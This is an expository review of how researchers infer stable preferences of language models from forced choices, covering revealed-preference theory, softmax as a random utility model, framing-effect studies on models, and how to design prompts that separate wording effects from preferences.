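# Inferring stable preferences of language models from choices made under different prompt framings

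## What a model's choice can and cannot tell us

Revealed preference analysis infers what an agent wants from what it chooses. Economists developed it to study consumers. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, traces it to Paul Samuelson, who showed in 1938 that what a person buys at some prices restricts what the same person would buy at others. Researchers now apply the method to large language models. They have a model choose between two options, repeat this over many pairs and infer a ranking from the choices. This ranking is the model's revealed preference, as distinct from its stated preference, which is what it says it values when asked in general terms.

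Such rankings would be useful in practice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a person who delegates decisions to a model cannot specify in advance what she wants in every case, so the model's own default attitude fills the gap. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked, and defined preferences as "stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks". Most of the difficulty is in showing that a disposition is stable, because models often answer differently when the same choice is reworded. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models chose option B in 4.3% of answers under one wording and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one.

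### How a language model produces a choice

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores, known as logits, into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random according to them. With $u_i(x)$ for the score of token $i$ after prompt $x$, the probability of that token is

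$$P(i \mid x, \tau) = \frac{\exp(u_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j(x)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a setting that the experimenter can usually choose. Suppose the prompt allows only the answers "A" and "B", and the score for A is higher by 1. At temperature 1 the model answers A about 73% of the time, at temperature 0.5 about 88%, and at temperature 0 always. A unanimous record at temperature 0 can therefore hide a narrow margin. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found this pattern in simulated purchases of diapers, where temperatures below 1 inflated the share of the leading brand.

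Most experiments use a forced choice, a question that allows only the listed options. A typical prompt, from *Incoherent Values?* (2026), describes two states of the world, asks which the model would prefer, and tells it to respond with only "A" or "B". A second version lets the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The experimenter can ask the question many times and count the answers or, where the developer exposes them, read the probabilities of "A" and "B". Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used the probabilities in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, and they say that treating a first-token probability as a preference is an assumption. The model produces that token before any reasoning, and it may choose differently if it reasons first.

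Researchers normally ask each question in a fresh context, a new conversation that contains nothing from earlier ones. Repeated answers to the same question are then independent draws from one distribution. The same model can also answer two wordings of a problem with no memory of the other, which is hard to arrange with people.

Repeating a prompt cannot show that a choice would stay the same if the prompt were reworded. *Mind the Gap* (2026) ran its models at temperature 0 and reported highly stable rankings across identical runs, but identical runs agree at that setting because the randomness is off. The study's five differently phrased templates are a better check. Raising the temperature does not help much either. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of models that book travel, found that five models consistently chose options by their position in the list, and four of the five still did so at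 temperature 0.7. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which asked a model to compare countries in several deployment contexts, the effects of context persisted at every temperature tried.

Buchanan and Foster prove that the softmax rule is mathematically identical to a random utility model, the standard statistical model in which an agent's choices follow a fixed utility plus random noise. They write the utility of token $i$ as $u_i(x) + \tau\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. This identity does not show that a model's scores are preferences, because it holds for every model that uses softmax, including one that answers "A" to everything. The scores count as a preference only if they depend on the options described in the prompt and not on the rest of it. Buchanan and Foster treat this as something to test, and they find that moving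 an option to another place in the menu can change the value a model assigns to it.

### Frames and the disease problem

The idea of a framing effect goes back to an experiment with students in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). In one group, 152 students imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure thing, A, and 28% chose the gamble, B. Another 155 students read the same story with the programs described by deaths. Under program C, 400 people would die. Under program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the sure thing, C, and 78% chose the gamble, D.

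Programs A and C are the same program described in different words, and so are B and D. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the respondents would have switched between the sure option and the gamble because of the wording alone. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. They also stated that a rational preference between options should not reverse when the frame changes, a standard the respondents had failed.

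Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" for the decision-maker's own conception of the problem. Later economists treated the frame as external to the decision-maker. *Framing, Information, and Welfare* (Caplin and Martin, 2020) defines it as a feature of the choice environment that somebody varies to influence a choice, without changing the available prizes or how much the decision-maker likes them. This meaning suits language models better, since an experimenter controls the prompt but cannot directly observe the model's conception of it.

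Whether two frames are equivalent is the experimenter's judgment, and the respondent may not share it. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) illustrates this with a study of lung cancer treatments in which one group read how many patients out of 100 would live and another read how many would die. The two descriptions are equivalent only to someone who recognizes that 90 patients living means 10 dying. Some changes are not reframings because they affect what the person wants. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018), Goldin and Reck give the example of a change in season, which leads a person who picks hot chocolate over ice cream in winter to do the reverse in summer.

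The remaining vocabulary comes from decision theory. The examples below concern an agent that must decide whether to treat a patient.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | One way of wording or presenting a decision problem | A prompt describes a treatment by the number of patients who survive it. |
| Equivalent frames | Frames that describe the same options, outcomes and probabilities in different words | One prompt has 90 of 100 patients living, and another has 10 of 100 dying. |
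| Preference | A ranking of outcomes that guides choice | The agent ranks a needless treatment above a missed illness. |
| Utility | A number for each outcome, higher for preferred outcomes | A needless treatment gets −1 and a missed illness −3. |
| Belief | The probability that an agent acts as if it assigns to a state of the world | The agent acts as if the patient has a 30% chance of being ill. |
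| Prior | The belief before taking in the information in the prompt | Before reading the test result, the agent puts the chance of illness at 1 in 8. |
| Posterior | The belief after taking it in | After reading that the test was positive, the agent puts the chance at 30%. |
| Information structure | Which signals an agent receives in each state of the world, and how often | The test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. |

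The last three rows are related by Bayes' rule. Of 80 such patients, 10 are ill and 70 are healthy. Nine of the ill patients and 21 of the healthy ones test positive, so 9 of the 30 positive tests, or 30%, come from ill patients.

In Caplin and Martin's framework, the information structure describes what the agent takes in, which may be less than what it is shown. Two prompts that state the same facts can therefore leave a model differently informed.

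### One choice, many pairs of belief and utility

Suppose a model decides whether to treat a patient, and only its errors carry a loss. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the patient being ill. Not treating has an expected loss of $p$ times the loss from a missed illness, and treating has an expected loss of $(1-p)$ times the loss from a false alarm. The model should treat when the first expected loss is larger.

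Suppose a model assigns probability $p = 0.3$ to a patient being ill and gives a missed illness three times the weight of a false alarm. The expected loss is 0.9 if it doesn't treat and 0.7 if it does, so it treats. If the model stops treating when the prompt is reworded, $p$ may have fallen to 0.2 with the weights unchanged, which makes the losses 0.6 and 0.8. Or $p$ may still be 0.3 and the relative weight of a miss may have fallen from 3 to 2, which makes them 0.6 and 0.7. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so they can't show on their own whether it now assigns a lower probability to illness or gives less weight to missing one.

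More questions of the same kind need not help. Dividing both sides by $(1-p)$ and by the cost of a false alarm turns the rule into

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} > 1$$

The choice depends only on the product of the odds of illness and the cost ratio. A wording that halves the odds for every patient therefore has the same effect as one that halves the cost ratio, and an experimenter could not tell them apart even by asking about a thousand patients.

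If the belief is known, the problem goes away. Medical statisticians exploit this: as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains, a man who would have a biopsy when told that his risk of cancer is 20% or more, and would refuse below that, reveals that he counts a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The inference rests on his accepting the 20%. With a language model even that step needs checking, since Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found that putting a probability into the prompt also shifted the costs implied by the model's decisions. (Their own method asks for the belief in a separate context.)

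Economists met the same difficulty with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and many experimenters read this as a preference for fairness. Manski imagined six types of proposer by combining two utility functions, one selfish and one fair, with three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half. A selfish proposer with $100 may offer $50 because he thinks that lower offers will probably be rejected and that only $50 is sure to be accepted. Another selfish proposer, more optimistic about low offers, offers $25. Manski concluded that choice data alone cannot support this kind of analysis, and urged economists to also ask people how likely they think the possible outcomes are.

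All of this assumes that the agent tries to get what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It splits behavior into a reward function, which encodes the agent's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and includes any biases. The paper proves that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof simply chooses a planner that ignores the goals and outputs the observed behavior. An agent that appears to pursue a goal competently could equally have the opposite goal and a planner that always picks the worst option. Favoring the simplest explanation does not rule out these degenerate pairs, because they are among the simplest. The paper is about humans, but the proof uses nothing specific to them. Any claim about a model's preferences therefore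 depends on an assumption about how the model decides, which observed choices alone cannot supply, however many there are.

### Four explanations of a shift

When a model treats the patient under one wording and declines under another, there are four broad explanations.

The model's preference may have changed, with the cost ratio dropping from 3 to 2. The role that the prompt assigns could cause such a change. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) starts from the view that models produce text by simulating characters, and that the preferences they display depend on which character they are simulating. A prompt that addresses the model as a hospital accountant might well get a different ratio from one that addresses it as an emergency doctor. The model may also never have had a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) concludes that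 the human annotators whose ratings help to train models lacked settled preferences and formed their judgments of harm on the spot, from whatever stood out in the wording.

The wording may instead have changed the model's prior. If the new prompt calls the visit a routine screening, the model may assume the patient comes from a healthier population and lower its prior from 1 in 8 to 1 in 13. The same positive test then yields a posterior of 20%, and the model stops treating. The experimenter's claim that the frames are equivalent looks doubtful in this case, because the wording carried evidence. Caplin and Martin's framework fixes the prior and does not cover frames that themselves signal something about the state of the world.

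A third explanation is that the model used the same information differently. Suppose it keeps the prior of 1 in 8 but, under a more tangled description of the test, acts as if 70% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones came up positive. The posterior is again 20%. Caplin and Martin illustrate this sort of shift with a later experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, in which people chose between two lotteries that paid out according to the color of a marble. One version listed the colors side by side, which made it obvious that the second lottery paid at least as much for every color, and all 88 participants chose it. The other version described the same lotteries but merged colors that paid the same prize, and 58% of 124 participants picked the worse one. It would be odd to conclude that these people had come to prefer less money, since the merged version hid the comparison from them.

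Finally, the model may have an answering habit, such as favoring the option listed first or the one labeled "A". If the rewording also moved "do not treat" to the top of the list, the answer can flip even though the belief and the cost ratio have not changed. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats any model whose choice flips with the order or the labels as responding to surface form rather than expressing a preference. Such habits are common. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, and in 26 of 30 sets of questions, reversing the order of the two changed the resulting ranking or the places where no ranking was possible. Such a habit is a real example of the goal-ignoring planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

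The boundaries are not always sharp. *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2014) separates the effect of an option's place in a list from the effect of how likely the first place is to hold the best option. A model trained on text whose writers tend to put the best option first could have learned the second effect, in which case what looks like a habit would be closer to a belief. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. Someone who wants the model to go on treating patients could tell it about costs, give it the base rate of the illness, present the test results more clearly, or shuffle the options, but at most one or two of these would address the actual cause.

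### What "stable preference" has to mean

Goldin and Reck show that a framing effect is a logical problem as well as a measurement problem, because it is inconsistent with assuming both that an agent's preference does not depend on the frame and that every choice reveals that preference. If both assumptions were true, the agent would make the same choice under either frame. When a framing effect occurs, at least one of them must be false.

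One response is to let utility vary with the frame. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (2025) develops this approach mainly for cues such as endorsements and "best-seller" banners, which shoppers may take as relevant to what they want, but the findings broadly apply to other kinds of framing, such as calling a product "75% lean" instead of "25% fat". A utility that varies in this way can describe the choices well, but a researcher who measures it under one wording can't use it to predict choices under another without also knowing how the wording affects it. This removes most of the value of measuring utility for somebody who wants to know what a model will do when users phrase things in their own way.

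Goldin and Reck still assume a fixed preference but weaken the other assumption, so that a choice reveals a preference only when the agent would make it under every frame. They acknowledge that this fails if the same bias operates in every frame. The caveat matters for language models because a model that always picks the first option will look perfectly consistent across a hundred rewordings if the options stay in the same order.

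Caplin and Martin's alternative allows choices to differ across frames. It requires the agent to have the same utility function and prior in every frame, update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and pick the option with the highest expected utility. Only the information structure may vary. By this standard, a model that treats under one wording and declines to treat under another can still have a stable preference, provided that the cost ratio is 3 both times and the second wording left it less well informed.

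We can infer stable preferences from a model's choices only if the model has a single utility that depends on outcomes rather than wording and holds across all equivalent frames. Its choices may differ between frames only because of what it believes or takes in, or because of random noise. The model must also have no answering habits, or the experimenter must be able to measure and remove their effects. If the preferences depend on the role the model is given, the conclusion applies only to the model in that role and may not extend to the same model in another.

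Stability can also be a matter of degree. Buchanan and Foster found that models' rankings of investments held up fairly well when the menu changed. They also found that the strength of preference varied, but that this affected choices only when two options were nearly tied. The same pattern appears in the patient example. At $p = 0.3$, a fall in the cost ratio from 3 to 2 reverses the decision. At $p = 0.8$, the same fall changes the comparison from 2.4 against 0.2 to 1.6 against 0.2, and the model treats in both cases. An experimenter who asked only about patients who were very probably ill would see no effect of wording, even though the model's cost ratio had fallen by a third.

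## How much wording changes what models choose

Published framing effects in language models range from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points. Part of this variation comes from experimental design, because wording has a larger effect when the options are nearly tied and the model must pick one. Some experiments also changed more than the wording, so a different choice in those experiments isn't evidence of inconsistency.

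### One probability stated two ways

The simplest rewording replaces a probability with its complement. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used 240 scenarios in which a person considers a treatment, an investment, a career move or a legal step. The chance of a good outcome was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. One prompt might state a 60% chance of achieving the favorable outcome, and the reworded version a 40% chance of not achieving it. Seven models responded to each prompt in a fresh context at temperature 0, advising "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

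The advice changed in 32.4% of cases but reversed between yes and no in only 0.63%. Most of the 2,153 changes were a single step toward caution under the loss wording, with 1,301 going from uncertain to no and 681 from yes to uncertain. The advice changed in 63.3% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4% for GPT-5, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B, the lowest of the seven models. Random variation explains little of the change. In a follow-up with three of the models, two answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to opposite wordings.

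These frames are equivalent by any ordinary standard. The two probabilities are exact complements, and two annotators checked all 240 scenarios for differences in facts, consequences or severity. A reader might still wonder why the person asking mentioned failure instead of success, but the prompts give no other reason for different advice. The models were inconsistent, though usually only slightly. Someone who acted only on a clear yes or no would rarely get opposite advice from the two wordings.

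The effects are much larger when a model must choose between two options that are about equally good on average. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses four scenarios modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Binz and Schulz had found a framing effect in GPT-3 on classic problems of this kind in 2023. Each scenario puts 600 units at risk, such as people or hectares of forest. The safe option keeps a third of them, and the gamble keeps all or none. Each scenario has a gain version and a loss version. Before choosing, a model could open some of seven cards with details such as cost, timing and the worst case, with the limit set at 0, 2, 3 or 4 cards.

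Six models made 11,519 choices at temperature 1, with the options in random order. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
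| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model gambled far more under loss wording. The gap was usually smaller with cards, but Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini still had gaps of 28 to 66 points, and GPT-4o-mini's was larger with four cards than with none. The November 2026 experiment tested six older models, from 2024 and 2025, and all of them answered without reasoning first.

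The frames here are slightly less equivalent than a probability and its complement. In the gain version of the outbreak scenario, the safe option saves 200 people for certain, and the text doesn't say what happens to the other 400. In the loss version, 400 people will die for certain. A reader could take the gain version to mean that at least 200 survive, which would make its safe option better than the one in the loss version. The original disease problem has the same ambiguity. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites experiments by David Mandel in which the classic framing effect in humans largely disappeared once the analysis allowed for how people read such numbers.

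For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the outbreak topic accounts for almost all of the gap that remained with cards. Without it, their gaps fall to between 0 and 3 points. But the other three topics share the ambiguity, so the ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation. The explicit mention of deaths, or the resemblance to a famous textbook problem, may also have contributed.

The cards also don't show that better-informed models are less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details count against the gamble, so a model that reads them has more reason to choose the safe option under either wording. Over all versions of the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap fell from 30 points with no cards to 8 with four, but the estimated effect of loss wording was about −2.1 both times on the log-odds scale, which is the scale on which softmax compares scores. An effect of that size lowers the share of safe choices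 from 50% to 11% when the options are tied, but only from 99% to 92% when the safe option is far ahead. The wording may have affected the model's scores just as much after it read the cards, but changed fewer choices because the options were no longer close.

### The threshold vote

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, the study of 82 models mentioned earlier, used an imagined vote in which anyone who votes A survives and anyone who votes B dies if B gets less than half of the votes. In one wording, which addresses the individual, every living human must choose, "if you choose option A, you will survive", and you will die if you choose B and fewer than 50% of people do the same. In the other, which describes the group, those who chose B will die if more than 50% choose A, and "everyone will survive" if more than 50% choose B.

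Each model answered each wording 20 times at temperature 0.1. The shares for option B given earlier, 4.3% under the individual wording and 68.8% under the group wording, are out of all replies, including refusals and other invalid ones. Among valid answers alone, they are 4.5% and 76.5%. The 14 Claude models chose A in all 210 valid answers to the individual wording and B in all 200 valid answers to the group wording. The three DeepSeek models' share for B rose only from 25% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance.

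The study supports its claim that the two wordings are equivalent with a table of who lives and who dies in each case, which is the same for both. But the table includes details that the prompts leave out. Only the individual wording states outright that voting A is safe. Under the group wording, a reader must infer this from the absence of any threat to people who vote A. Only the group wording mentions that everyone can survive if B wins, but it doesn't specify who is voting or what happens in an exact tie. A reader who draws all the right inferences gets almost the same rules from both wordings, but a model that has to answer with a single letter may not draw them. In Caplin and Martin's terms, the two prompts could leave the model differently informed while its preference stays the same.

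A more serious problem is that even a careful reader can have good reason to vote differently under the two prompts, because the result of a vote for B depends on how other people vote. Neither prompt gives any information about that except through its wording, which is a clue if the other voters read the same text. A text promising that everyone will survive if B wins will probably attract more votes for B than one that opens with a guarantee of personal safety.

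Suppose a voter wants to support B for the sake of the people who will choose it anyway, but considers their own death 20 times worse than withholding that support. This voter should choose B whenever the chance that B falls short is below 5%. If they estimate that chance at 2% after reading the group wording and 90% after reading the individual wording, they will vote B the first time and A the second, even though their utility function is the same.

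The vote shows that the 82 models' choices depend heavily on wording, which matters to anyone who deploys them. It does not show that their preferences are inconsistent, because the wording may instead have changed how many people they expected to vote for B. The experimenters recorded only the votes. To tell a changed belief from a changed preference, they would have had to ask the models for that number or fix it in the prompt.

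An exploratory split of the answers by visible reasoning is consistent with some models having missed the unstated guarantee. Without visible reasoning, models chose B 5.4% of the time under the individual wording and 81.1% under the group wording. With it, they chose B 0.3% and 25.4% of the time. A model that reasons through the rules can work out that A is safe under both wordings. However, this was not a controlled comparison of the same models with reasoning on and off, so other differences between the models may have contributed.

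### The same odds in different stories

Payne kept the odds fixed and changed the scenario. Five models chose among a sure half point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points, all worth half a point on average. Depending on the scenario, the points stood for market share, career progress, a lead in a championship game, territory or control of a trade route. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version, and each model answered each version 25 times.

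The championship story produced the largest effect of any study here. The models took the riskiest option in 0.8% of answers to the gain version and 85.6% of answers to the loss version. The effect was reversed in the career story, where the share choosing the safe option rose from 41.6% with gain wording to 87.2% with loss wording. A story about a business merger showed almost no effect.

The odds are the same in both versions, but the situations differ. In the gain version of the championship story, the game is tied with two minutes left, so a sure lead of half a point is valuable. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and none of the options comes close to making that up. A coach who cares only about winning should take the sure lead in the first case and has nothing to lose by gambling in the second. GPT-4o gave much the same reason for its choice. The loss version of the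 career story also changes the situation by describing an industry with widespread layoffs, where a guaranteed job is worth more. These results show models responding to circumstances, as a decision-maker with stable preferences would.

Payne's data also include English and French versions of a story about a border dispute, which are much closer to equivalent. Under loss wording, the models chose to negotiate, the safe option, 25.2% of the time in English and 24.8% in French. Under gain wording, they chose it 67.5% of the time in English and 40.0% in French. This 27.5-point difference between languages is better evidence of a framing effect than the 85-point one, because a translation can shift the connotations of a word such as "opportunity" but doesn't change the facts of the situation, as putting a team 15 points behind does. The models tested were GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude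 Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking, all of which their developers have since replaced.

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 24,070 dilemmas about moral choices, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicting personal obligations. They generated rewritten versions meant to change how each dilemma was told but keep its facts, and counted how often three small open models from 2024 switched to the other option. As a baseline, they measured how often a plain paraphrase made the same models switch.

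| Change to the prompt | Choices that flipped | Flipped by a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Retelling that favors a particular value | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
| One option described by short-term effects, the other by long-term effects | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
| More vivid description of one option | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

The ranges cover the three models. Vivid language reversed choices no more often than ordinary paraphrasing, which reversed roughly one in six. The value-laden retelling clearly had an effect beyond that of paraphrasing. Without the paraphrase baseline, all three kinds of rewriting would look like sources of bias.

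It is less clear whether that retelling preserved the facts. An automated check that agreed well with human raters gave the rewrites high scores for doing so, but in one published example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". The two descriptions give different information to a moderator deciding whether to remove the post, since many contested ideas are harmless. The study also slanted each rewrite toward the option the model had originally rejected. The flip rates therefore measure how easily a slanted account can change a model's first choice, and a neutral rewording would probably have less effect.

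Wording can also change answers to factual questions, where preference plays no part. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, asked nine open models factual questions about law, medicine and finance, phrasing each question in several ways while keeping the evidence fixed. One phrasing might ask whether a person's problem is a matter for the courts, and another might state that it is not and ask the model to confirm this. They found that a model can have good average accuracy and still get almost no case right under all of its phrasings. Some phrasings added a misleading premise, but others changed only the form of the question. These failures must come from how a model reads or answers a question, and the same weakness could explain part of the shift when models are asked to make a choice.

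### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the stakes were gains or losses, whether the prompt asked for an explanation, and whether it stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past outcomes. Each model answered each version ten times at temperature 1.

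The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, usually picked the gamble with the higher expected payoff. Among the best-known ones (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), the correlation with a perfect payoff maximizer ranged from 0.86 to 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, it was below 0.5. Ge and colleagues also report that gain or loss framing had little effect on the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones, which were more sensitive to framing than people were.

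The last finding is surprising, and it probably results from how the study scores consistency. With $p_{\text{gain}}$ and $p_{\text{loss}}$ for the shares of answers that choose a given gamble in the two versions, the score is the average of

$$1 - \left|\,p_{\text{gain}} - (1 - p_{\text{loss}})\,\right|$$

A model gets the top score if it always chooses a gamble in the gain version and never chooses it in the loss version. This would make sense if the loss version turns every win into a loss of the same size, since the better gamble then becomes the worse one. Ge and colleagues' reference to "pure-loss prospects" is consistent with this reading. But winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes, so the two versions would not be equivalent frames.

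The score can then penalize a stable preference. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $30 to a gamble on winning $100, and also prefers a sure loss of $30 to a gamble on losing $100. A fixed dislike of risk explains both choices, but the agent scores 0. An agent that takes the sure gain but gambles on the loss scores 1, a pattern Tversky and Kahneman attributed to people.

A true rewording would adjust the starting amount so that the final amounts stay the same. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) quotes a classic example from Kahneman and Tversky. In one version, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

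Other work uses "framing" just as broadly. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* studies choices between a reward now and a reward later. It reports that models respond to the size of the amounts and to whether they are gains or losses, both of which change the outcomes. It also reports that models respond to whether the prompt states that taking one reward means getting zero at the other date, which leaves the outcomes unchanged.

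Ge and colleagues show that their reasoning models calculate expected payoffs reliably and follow the result. This protects a model from the effects of wording when a calculation settles the question, but it may not help when the answer depends on how much risk is acceptable, such as whether a person should accept a treatment with a 40% chance of success. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the stable reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study, yet its advice changed in 32.6% of the cases that Zhang and colleagues gave it. GPT-5, which also reasons, did no better.

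The most recent models in this group of studies were also inconsistent. The forum post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, using 28 pairs of gambles. The models often chose the gamble with a likely, modest payoff but put a higher value on the one with an unlikely, large payoff. Psychologists found the same reversal in people in the 1970s. Choosing and pricing are different tasks, but a stable ranking should produce the same winner in both. The inconsistency persisted at the highest reasoning settings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, and these numbers may not apply to them.

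### What makes the effect smaller

Training in mathematical reasoning is the best-supported explanation for the difference between the two groups. Ge and colleagues compared open models that share a base but differ in later training, and the versions trained for reasoning were consistently in the more rational group. In a fitted model of choice, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a decisiveness of 57 for gains and 0.01 for losses, where values near 0 mean choosing at random. The mathematical version had 1,000 for gains, the highest value allowed, and 403 for losses. In the Olmo 3 family, Ge and colleagues suspect that most of the difference arises in the first stage of fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers. Training also affects how much a model reasons before it answers, and these comparisons cannot fully separate the two.

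Asking an ordinary model to reason helps less. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models closer to the payoff maximizer, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of the gain. Both requests moved Claude Haiku 4.5 further away. The study did not control whether the explanation came before or after the choice, and an explanation written after the choice cannot have influenced it.

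In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning and an instruction to judge objectively both increased flips. The instruction raised the overall flip rate from 22–32% to 51–53%. Two random answers to a yes-or-no question would differ half the time, so the instruction may have made these small models erratic rather than more sensitive to framing. A method that altered the models' internal activations and told them to rely on their core values had lower flip rates, between 13% and 21%.

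Instructions helped a little in larger models. Zhang and colleagues told three models to identify both probabilities and base their decision on the underlying numbers, which reduced changes in advice from 34.2% to 22.8%. Bini and colleagues told models from 2023 and 2024 to think like a rational investor and found a modest improvement. Among those now outdated models, larger ones answered questions about preference more like humans, biases included, and answered questions about probability more accurately.

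Stating both probabilities in the prompt worked far better. When Zhang and colleagues did this, advice changed in only 6.7% of cases, about as often as when a model answers the same prompt again. This is a practical fix for advice tools, but it is less useful for finding out what a model prefers, because it works by making the two prompts nearly identical. If a model advises "no" under the loss wording and "uncertain" under the gain wording, its answer to the combined prompt is a third observation, which may not reflect the model's preference any better than the other two.

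Removing the story appeared to eliminate the effect. Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same three bets in mathematical notation, and their answers were indifferent 98% and 100% of the time, respectively, whether the notation described gains or losses. Payne concludes that the bias lies in the language of the scenarios. But o3's printed working takes a linear value function as given, so a point is worth the same at any level and risk does not matter. If the prompt specified this function, it also specified what the models should prefer, and indifference was the correct answer.

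When Payne then required a choice, both models took the sure option every time under both frames. Nothing in the notation favored either of the tied options, so the models may have a stable dislike of risk that appears once the story is removed. However, the sure option was also labeled $A_1$, and a habit of picking the first label would produce the same results.

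## Setting up the questions so that wording can be separated from preference

Rewording a question can easily change other things too. A detail may drop out, the sure option may move to the top of the list, or the new prompt may give the model a different role. An experimenter who wants to attribute a shift in choices to the wording has to write, arrange and repeat the questions in ways that rule out these other changes as causes.

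### From a formal problem to a set of prompts

It helps to write the decision down formally before describing it in prose. For the patient example, the formal problem lists the two options, the two states of health, the base rate of the illness, how often the test is positive in each state, and an outcome for each option in each state. It leaves out the utilities of those outcomes, because the experiment is supposed to measure them. The experimenter then writes several descriptions and checks that a reader could recover every item on the list from each one and would find nothing extra. The two prompts in the threshold vote would have failed this check, because they did not state the same details.

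If a study describes each choice in only two ways, once as a gain and once as a loss, it is hard to tell whether the framing or a single word changed the model's answer. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare jokes, potential accident victims, cities and isotopes, with 50 items in each set. Every pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with randomly assigned labels, and the models answered each version several times. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, so each set needs 9,800 combinations of pair, wording and order before any repetition. The choices were still inconsistent within a single wording and order, so changes in wording and order can't explain all of the inconsistency, and the models may lack a stable ranking.

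In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wording after the fact by fitting utilities to the choices of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini under different languages, typing errors, option labels and phrasings of the question. The resulting utilities were strongly correlated, which suggests that the broad ranking is stable under these changes. However, the rephrasings changed only the question ("Which option do you prefer?" against "Which of these choices would you select?") and not the description of the outcomes. A correlation over hundreds of very different outcomes can also stay high while many near-ties flip, and wording affects near-ties the most.

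Each prompt should go into a fresh context. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) warns that when a model sees a general question and its variants in one chat, it tends to stay consistent with its first answer, which would hide the inconsistency the study was looking for.

Repeating a prompt measures random variation but not the effect of its wording, so a small spread can make a score look more stable than it is. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave Claude Opus 4 a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire 20 times. The total score averaged 178 on a scale from 42 to 294, with a standard deviation below 5. When they added an instruction to return the answer inside a code block, the average rose to 204, a shift of more than five standard deviations.

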